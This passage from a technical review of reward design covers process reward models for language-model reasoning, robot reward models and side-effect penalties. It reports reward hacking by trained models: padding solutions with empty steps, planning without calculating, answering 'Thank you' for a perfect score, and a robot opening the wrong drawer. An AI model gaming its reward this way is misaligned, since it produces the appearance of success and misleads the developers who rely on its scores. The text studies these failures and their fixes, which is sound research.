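| Add the changes in score, starting from 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add the logarithms of the scores | −1.05 | −0.87 | −1.05 |

Each step's score already includes the chance of getting the answer right, so adding ten scores counts the same future success ten times and rewards padding. Language-model training usually has no discount, so the problem here is repeated counting, not double discounting. Adding a reward for the correct answer may not fix this. If that reward is 5, the padded solution averages 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, while the better one gets 7.3.

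Rewarding each step by the change in score removes the gain from padding, because the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping. A step that leaves the score at 0.9 gets no reward, however often the model repeats it. The total still depends on the final score, so a scorer that overrates finished solutions can mislead the model unless a check of the final answer replaces that score.

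Scoring a solution by its lowest step score also gives no reward for extra steps, but it ranks these two solutions wrongly. This method suits correctness scores better than values, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, whereas a low value early on may only mean that the problem is hard.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each step with the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. This reward is never positive, so adding steps can't raise the total. It favours short answers, and an answer with no steps would get the maximum total of 0.

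### Padding in practice

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested summed step scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the score of every step. The scorer had learned from hard labels, which were based on a 7-billion-parameter model's eight attempts to finish the solution from each step.

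The trained model learned to write many short steps that did nothing. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues then tried two fixes, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at 0, so no step can earn a positive reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step.

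| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell later. Both repairs prevented the collapse but improved little on the plain reward for correct answers. Across Gao and colleagues' six models, combining the repairs raised MATH accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with that reward, and in one case slightly lowered it.

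Delta resembles a reward for progress but has the opposite sign. When its rewards are summed from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving that step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The model can therefore no longer collect future scores, but a safe opening still raises the total. If a correct answer were worth 1, the padded solution in the example would average 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while the better one would get 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. Gao and colleagues gave the answer a weight of 5, which puts the better solution ahead, with 5.6 against 5.4.

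The scorer may have been right about the opening steps. On a problem that the larger model solves half of the time, a first step with no content barely changes the model's chances and gets a hard label of 1 almost every time. A score of 0.98 for "Understand pattern" is then reasonable, even though the step contributes nothing. Nobody has checked this by having the completer continue from the padded solutions. If it succeeded about as often as the scores predicted, the only mistake would be adding the scores up.

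Summing values doesn't always have this result. Wang and colleagues also used their scores as rewards after every step, and the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a reward model scored only whole solutions. They limited sequences to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and used a tenth of the learning rate Gao and colleagues used for their small model. Either choice might have prevented padding, but neither team tested this.

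### The same failure without a value

Padding alone doesn't show that the reward includes a forecast of success. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their scorer on PRM800K, where people had marked individual steps for correctness, so its scores didn't estimate a completer's chance of success. When they used the summed scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, training still collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

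In this case, the model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. The scorer gave high scores to steps that discussed an approach and negative scores to wrong calculations, so training on the sum of the scores made the model plan more and calculate less. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, the model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never substituted any numbers.

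Cheng and colleagues' remedy gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing. In practice they use a smooth approximation that puts most of the weight on low scores. With this method, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

Their table gives an average of 49.3% for this method, but the five results it lists average 48.3%, the same as for checked answers alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from AMC23, a contest benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages were within a percentage point of one another.

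Minimum scoring delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score can't reflect that no solution will follow, and a greeting contains no mathematical error. Strictly speaking, this isn't a misjudged step either, because the reward measured the absence of mistakes when people wanted a solution.

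*PRPO* (2026) argues that keeping only the minimum discards most of the scorer's information, particularly about good steps. It also found that training on process rewards alone tends to collapse early, and adds the outcome reward to prevent this.

### Progress under another policy

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of a correct answer. This change is called the step's advantage. They measure it under a separate model, the prover policy, and add it to the ordinary reward for the final answer.

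When trained on the prover's value instead, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can still solve a restated problem, so the step has a high value, but its advantage is about zero. In one example, the model rephrased a question about choosing 4 people out of 25, quoted the correct formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own score from the prover, so this differs from the repeated counting that Gao and colleagues found. They acknowledge that value and advantage would produce the same update if training could score every possible next step exactly, since the two would differ by the same amount for every step. In practice, training samples only a few steps. Subtracting the earlier value reduces the noise and stops rewarding an empty step for prospects that existed before it.

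The model's own advantage won't do as the extra reward, because ordinary training on final answers already uses it. The prover also has to be of middling strength. Suppose a good step leaves the model with a 20% chance of success and a bad one leaves it with 5%. A prover that makes several attempts and keeps a correct one sees a different gap:

| Attempts by the prover | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
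|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A prover that nearly always succeeds doesn't help distinguish the two steps, and neither does one that nearly always fails. Setlur and colleagues proved a bound on improvement that rises when the prover's advantages differ more between the model's possible steps, and falls when the steps that are good for the prover differ too much from those that are good for the model. When they used the scores to choose among partial solutions, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or thirty-two.

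In reinforcement learning on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding progress gave more than 7% higher accuracy than rewarding only outcomes, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the larger model learned from a weaker model's chances of success.

Such a reward still depends on what the prover can do. If a clever substitution lowers the prover's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, the step loses 0.4, even if the model in training could have finished from there. Because each step is credited separately, later gains don't cancel that loss the way they would in potential-based shaping. The reward for the final answer has to make up for the loss, which is one reason Setlur and colleagues never use the prover's progress alone.

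They also reject scoring steps by their mathematical correctness. A model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer, and penalizing all of them would discourage useful exploration.

### Step rewards in 2026

The labels from 2023 are still in use. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes soft and hard labels as the two common ways to estimate a step's quality. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares its method with two baselines, sampled continuations and the progress measure from Setlur and colleagues.

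Several recent designs avoid rewarding a step for a high score that the solution already had. *SHAPE* (2026) rewards the gain in estimated potential and applies a discount that depends on each segment's length. It reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the level after every earlier step, so a model can't earn credit by losing confidence and regaining it.

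Others change what the score measures. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) estimates the chance that the solution hasn't yet gone irretrievably wrong, which can only fall as the solution gets longer. It then uses potential-based shaping to turn that estimate into rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that scorers can rate fluent wrong solutions highly. It keeps the reward for correct answers and subtracts the wrong solutions' average process score from each wrong solution's score, so that wrong solutions get no net process reward as a group.

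Padding remains a risk wherever the reward depends on how the model divides its text. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) notes that a model can split one large step into many tiny ones to increase the amount of rewarded text. Its remedy is to shorten the rewarded part of the solution by an amount that worked in its tests but is not expected to be best everywhere. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), none of the many step-reward designs tested on three model sizes and two datasets provided a useful signal.

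### When the scorer is wrong

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using step scores as the only reward. One of their scorers, from Skywork, estimates the probability of success. They used only its score for the last step, so the model couldn't be rewarded repeatedly for the same chance of success.

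The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. An accurate value can't be 0.8 for solutions that are almost always wrong, so this failure comes from the scorer. Tiwari and colleagues then had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, this lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the increase.

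Their other scorer, from Qwen, looks for the first error, and they used its lowest step score as the reward. The model soon answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response earned a perfect reward of 1.0, but the model's accuracy was 0%. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure with "Thank you" and a scorer from a different developer.

These runs are good evidence that training on step scores alone can still fail, but weaker evidence that the scores prevented learning. The problems were very hard for such a small model, and Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy might have stayed low with that reward too.

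### Other reasons for long or short answers

When a model's answers grow longer during training, the step reward may not be the cause. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that answers kept getting longer during standard reinforcement learning, even on simple questions that the model had answered perfectly at its first attempt. It attributes this to the training loss, which counts every token and so gives longer answers more weight.

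A model can also write fewer steps for reasons unrelated to the steps' scores. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the software compared each step with the average step in other answers, which penalised answers with more steps. The model stopped putting blank lines between steps and wrote its whole solution as a single step. *ExpRL* (2026) reports that most of a model's step headings disappeared when training combined step rewards with a length limit. The headings largely survived without the limit, although that run used a different version of the model.

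## Do robot reward models credit progress or the requested result?

Software can rarely check whether a robot has folded a towel properly, so developers train robot reward models on video. Asking people to score every frame would take too long, and most available videos show successful demonstrations, so many of these models learn from labels based on how far into the video each frame appears. In a successful demonstration, a later frame is usually closer to the requested result. But a robot in training often fails, and in a failed attempt a later frame may be no closer to that result.

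### Labels from the clock

Suppose a demonstration of putting a cup on a shelf takes 20 seconds. At second 3 the cup is still on the table, and at second 12 the robot is carrying it. In another recording, a robot is also carrying the cup at second 12, but drops it. One second later, the scene looks like second 3 of the demonstration. The robot starts again and finishes at second 30.

| Score | Just before the drop | One second later |
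|---|---|---|
| Share of this recording's time that has passed | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Position of the matching frame in the demonstration | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Seconds to go from the matching frame | 8 | 17 |
| Expected return, if the robot recovers 95% of the time | 0.92 | 0.80 |

If a developer labels the flawed recording by elapsed time, the label keeps rising during the drop. Training on frame order has the same fault, because the frame with the cup back on the table comes later. Developers can avoid this by taking time labels only from clean demonstrations and relying on the model to match new scenes to them. The second and third rows show the scores the model would give if it matched the scenes correctly. But clean demonstrations contain no drops, so a model can also fit their labels by tracking something else that changes with time, such as how far the arm has moved.

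The number of steps or seconds remaining also depends on the robot's speed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that a slow robot needs more time to finish than a fast one in the same situation.

Expected return, by contrast, depends on how well the robot can recover from the drop. The last row assumes a reward of 1 on completion, a discount of 0.99 per second, and certain success before the drop. The value falls by only 13% because this robot is good at picking up cups. That forecast is correct and would help someone decide whether to step in. But for a robot that could never pick the cup up again, the value would fall to 0.

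Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames. For frames u and v in a demonstration with T frames, the label is

d(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1)

The pairs can run forward or backward in time, so labels range from −1 to 1. At one frame per second, the cup demonstration has 21 frames, and going from second 12 back to second 3 is labelled −9/20 = −0.45. A network that recognised both scenes would give the drop the same score. During training, the robot's reward for each step is the predicted distance from one frame to the next, plus a bonus for completing the task.

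This distance is measured along the recorded route, including any detours, unlike a quasimetric. It matches the shortest route only if the demonstrator is optimal, which Liu and colleagues assume in their theoretical justification.

The method also has trouble when two moments look alike. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a hand passes the same point on its way to a drawer and on its way back, first 4 steps from the end and then 1 step from it. A network that sees single frames can only learn the average, 2.5. They suggest showing it several recent frames.

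They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 demonstration videos for each. Within 200,000 steps per task, the robots succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten, and the method outperformed the benchmark's handwritten reward. Scripted controllers produced the demonstrations, so time was probably a better guide to progress than it would be in recordings of people or half-trained robots. The predicted distances are also plain increments without the factor γ. This form left Robo-Dopamine's robots stalled near the goal, so the completion bonus is important.

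### What happens to the score after a setback

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 to test whether reward models detect setbacks. It contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures were natural. Annotators marked when a robot achieved part of a task, failed an attempt or lost something it had achieved. Software turned these marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise.

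The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including 19 specialised reward models and seven general-purpose vision-language models. For 17,381 one-second transitions in which the task state changed, they checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction. About a tenth of the transitions were falls.

Researchers usually test robot reward models by measuring how closely their scores correlate with elapsed time in successful recordings. A control that ignored the video and used only elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000 on this measure, higher than any evaluator, even though it never registered a loss of progress.

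| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Share of falls registered | Share of predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0% | – |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |
| RynnValue (4B) | 0.459 | 51% | 15% |

No evaluator detected falls reliably. RoboReward, which grades attempts from 1 to 5, left its score unchanged on 73% of transitions. RynnValue detected half of the falls, but about 85% of the falls it predicted were false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it lowered its score, but it missed three-quarters of the falls.

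In one recording, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf off the table, which reduced the task state to zero. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted for this recording fell to nearly zero. Two others ended with higher scores than before the accident.

The researchers also examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended before completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with task state on most of these attempts. Robometer's score did so on 75% of them. But for every evaluator, the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so the effect was widespread but typically small.

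Placements in the wrong location were harder for the vision-language models to detect than some other setbacks. The models detected only 4–35% of the falls that followed such a placement when they compared two consecutive frames, and 0–6% when they saw the whole video. Unlike a dropped cup, a cup placed neatly in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. The benchmark has only 54 falls of this kind, so the exact rates are uncertain.

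Many evaluators also reported progress when the video didn't show the task. On 22 videos whose camera angle hid everything relevant, six of the seven vision-language models answered "closer to done" on 55–99% of the frame pairs. The prompt forced them to choose between closer and further, so these answers show a default guess rather than a confident mistake.

The best evaluators were much better at judging whole attempts by their final scores. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random pick. Among the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores, all of Robometer's and 93% of RoboReward's were full successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward can therefore be useful for filtering recordings even though it registers almost no setbacks.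 TOPReward, however, picked the most complete attempt less often than chance.

### How people rank the same attempts

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, where people score robots' attempts from 0 to 100. For pairs of attempts at the same task, they checked whether each reward model preferred the same one as the human evaluator. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs. On tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

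Part of this disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over all frames of an attempt. One of the models, ReWiND, predicts progress so far, so a long failure can have a higher total than a quick success. The same mistake rewarded padded solutions in language-model training.

Individual recordings show a problem that doesn't depend on adding. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured some of the nuts outside the plate, and two of the models kept raising their rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of failures in the training data. They report that giving one of the models videos of real failures as examples improved its agreement with people.

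### The wrong drawer

An inaccurate score matters more once a policy trains on it. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further on different rewards. Robometer's reward was its estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt, not its separate progress estimate.

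Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward in training | Requested drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
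| True completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The true reward raised success and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged, with a 1.6-point increase that is within the margin of error. The three learned rewards raised both success and wrong-drawer failures. All five policies trained on Robometer's success estimate showed the same pattern. The published recipe uses progress estimates and ends an attempt once the estimated success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

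Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each condition and no further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size.

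A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This figure was 91% for failures in which the robot opened neither drawer, but only 54% for failures in which it opened the wrong one. The overall figure was close to 91% because the robot opened neither drawer in 352 of the 424 failures.

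Robometer's error is a failure to check which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by rescoring recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the averages fell below 0.02. Robometer therefore distinguished the kind of action requested, but not the drawer. Its success estimate doesn't calculate how far away either drawer is or how easily the robot can open it, so removing knowledge of the dynamics from the reward model would not correct the error.

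### Why both outcomes became more common

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues used a standard formula for training that starts from an existing policy, π₀, and discourages large changes to it. The new policy π maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] over the attempts τ that the new policy makes. It is 0 if the policies are the same, and β sets how much change costs. If π can give each attempt any probability, as long as the probabilities add up to 1, then at the maximum the following must be the same for every attempt:

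r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

Otherwise, moving probability from one attempt to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the old one reweighted by exponentiated reward.

Behaviour that is already common therefore has an advantage. If the old policy makes attempt A ten times as often as attempt B, the new policy will still favour A unless B's reward is higher by more than β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. An attempt that the old policy never makes will still have zero probability, however high its reward. So what the agent can easily do affects training even when the reward model has no information about reachability.

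The formula also predicts which kinds of outcome will grow. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of outcome c changes from p₀(c) to about

p₀(c) × [1 + (average reward for c − average reward for all attempts)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average, even if another outcome scores higher. In the drawer task, the average Robometer score was 0.32. As a rough illustration, suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome.

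| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Neither | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures. But at first, the robot mostly opened neither drawer, and Robometer scored both other outcomes far higher than that.

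Luo and colleagues made a more careful calculation by reweighting each of the starting policy's 512 recorded attempts. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, including three repeats, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Luo and colleagues set β to match the reward gained in training, so the comparison tests how the gain divides between outcomes, not how large it is. Their training algorithm also limits the size of each update instead of using the exact penalty in the calculation, and it can produce new behaviour, which reweighting can't.

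Stronger optimisation can reduce success. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined its movements. In one run, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4. Across the two tasks and two reward models tested in this version, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 20 runs.

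### Predictions and a repair

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. They did this for a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, not between either score and the average for all attempts.

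When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube stood there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase when the decoy was in that position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. The researchers predicted no increase for two other set-ups, one with the cubes swapped and one that also trained with a blue decoy. In both, wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0% and successes rose to more than 80%.

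The starting policy stacked the target and the decoy about equally often in that set-up, 24 and 26 times in 128 attempts, so a head start can't explain the 69%. The difference came from the scores, which averaged 0.55 for the target and 0.67 for the decoy.

Luo and colleagues recommend using the rule as a check before training. A developer runs the starting policy, labels its wrong-object failures, and compares the average score of those failures with that of the attempts they could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and seven of the predictions were made in advance. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, the developer can only label failures they have thought of.

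They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets little credit.

Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, similar to training on the true reward. In the stacking set-up that had gone wrong, it reduced wrong stacks from 20% to 0% and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

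Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, made the robot worse at its task. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back, although the trained policy can then run on a real robot. The repair also hides side effects. A robot that opens the middle drawer and breaks a vase could still receive the full score, because the software would restore the vase before scoring.

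### Learning from setbacks

Researchers have also tried to correct the labels. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use clean demonstrations to set the scale of progress and real setbacks to teach the model when its score should fall. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, it is hard to say how much progress the drop cost. But the score after the drop should clearly be lower than the scores before it and after the recovery. For a frame after the drop with score p, the loss is

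max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

where m is a chosen margin. If the scores before the drop and after the recovery are 0.60 and 0.62, the score after the drop is 0.58 and m is 0.1, the loss is 0.08² = 0.0064. It reaches 0 once the score after the drop is at most 0.50. The labels also cover stalls, where the score should stay about level, and setbacks from which the robot never recovers.

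Nie and colleagues use potential-based shaping to add the predicted progress to a completion reward, and they set the potential to 0 at the end of the task. Wrong progress estimates should therefore slow learning without changing the best policy.

On four simulated tasks, average success over the whole of training was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% after adding preferences between whole attempts, and 36.7% after adding the relations between moments. Turning off the relation loss while keeping the same mix of data gave 19.1%, which is good evidence that the relations themselves helped.

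Time labels were still necessary. A model that continued training on the relations alone satisfied more of them, but it gave nearly every frame the same score, so its shaping reward was almost zero. The combined model satisfied 54% of the relations in new recordings of setbacks, compared with 42% for the model trained on time labels alone. It trains robots better but still often misses setbacks.

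On physical robots, Nie and colleagues compared success after 30 minutes of training:

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| With Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| With Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Adapting the model to each task took five successful and five flawed recordings, and annotating the flawed ones took about a minute. The initial training took far more data and annotation. It used about 20,000 hours of video and a collection of setbacks that people and an AI model had annotated, drawn from about 100,000 robot recordings.

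### Checking one step at a time

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) replaces a vision-language model's overall progress score with a separate reward for each step of the task. One model first splits the task into steps and writes a small reward function for each, such as a reward for moving the gripper towards the cup. During training, another model uses camera images to judge only whether the robot has completed the current step. If it judges the step complete, the software gives a one-time bonus and switches to the next step's reward. The policy also receives the number of the current step.

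RoboStep averaged 49.0% success on 75 simulated tasks, compared with 11.8% for the best of five visual progress models. It had an advantage in this comparison because its small reward functions can use exact object positions from the simulator, while the progress models work from images. A fairer test used the same small reward functions in both conditions and checked completion with exact rules. Activating the reward functions one step at a time gave 67.8% success, compared with 42.8% when all were active at once.

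Keeping track of steps also helped robots recover. Zhang and colleagues disturbed trained robots partway through four tasks, undoing some of their progress. The robots completed the task 76.0% of the time when the vision-language model could move the step number back, but only 1.5% of the time when the number stayed the same, because the policy continued as if the lost step were still complete. The robots had received no training in recovery, so the improvement came from correcting the step number given to the policy, not from a better reward.

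False approvals hurt the method more than false rejections. When Zhang and colleagues made the check wrongly approve 30% of incomplete steps, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When it wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, success fell only to 66.0%, because the robot could try the check again. Checking more often creates more chances for a false approval. If each check of an incomplete step has a 5% chance of approving it, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of approving it at least once. On one set of tasks, success rose from 12.7% to 31.4% when the check ran every 128 steps instead of every 16.

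These remedies could handle the wrong drawer differently. A robot that smoothly opens the upper drawer doesn't stall, drop anything or recover, so Event2Reward's relations provide no basis for lowering its score. RoboStep's check could reject the attempt if the step description names the middle drawer, but only if the vision-language model can identify which drawer is open.

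## When is reachability itself part of what is wanted?

Suppose the robot can save a few steps on its way to the parcel by cutting through the storeroom and letting the door lock with the only key inside. The owner needs nothing from the storeroom today, so a reward of 10 for the parcel and 0 for everything else favours the short cut. Most owners would object, because they want the storeroom to be reachable tomorrow. A reward that doesn't depend on the dynamics can capture this preference only through a rule such as "never leave the key in the storeroom", which becomes unnecessary once somebody cuts a second key.

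### Penalising lost access

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this kind of want into a penalty. They wanted agents to avoid needless damage without anybody having to list every kind of damage in advance. In one of their examples, a vase stands in the shortest path across a room. In another, the agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

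r(s, a) − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a state to compare with, such as the one in which the agent started. The measure d depends on reachability, which they define as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y. This converts a temporal distance into a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a parcel 8 steps away has a reachability of 0.430, and a place the robot can never get to has a reachability of 0.

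The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline), which measures how hard it is to get back. But it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

d = (1/|S|) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The difference matters in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. Both routes leave the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting state, so the simple penalty is 1 for both. Suppose the room has 100 states, and the sideways push puts 10 of them out of reach while the push into the corner puts 60 out of reach. Without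 discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 0.1 for the sideways push and 0.6 for the push into the corner.

In the experiment, reaching the goal added 50 to the reward and each move subtracted 1. On a scale where 0 means the agent pushed the box into the corner and 1 means it took the safe route, agents scored 0 with no penalty, 0 with the simple penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best true performance. A developer who can't measure true performance would have to guess β.

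The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. In a second gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, every state that contains the sushi is out of reach, so an agent that compares with the starting state takes the sushi off the belt. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this, but fails in a third gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent. The agent therefore lifts it off, collects the reward, and puts it back to avoid further penalties. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, so the agent pays once for saving the vase and gains nothing by breaking it. These are the results for relative reachability with discounting:

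| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Safe | Safe |
| Never having acted | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Doing nothing at this step | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Even the stepwise baseline can fail. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car is not penalized, because the spill is compared with a crash.

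The formula also treats all states alike, whereas people care much more about access to some than to others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. The software could then store what the owner wants separately from the dynamics again, although computing the penalty would still require the dynamics. Suppose the owner gives access to the storeroom a weight of 5, and the robot is one step away. If the door locks for good, reachability drops from 0.9 to 0 and the penalty is 4.5. If the robot carries a second key, locking the door causes no drop and no penalty, but the weight is still 5.

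### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the likelihood that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment that the right goal needs. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

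penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary rewards i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

total reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

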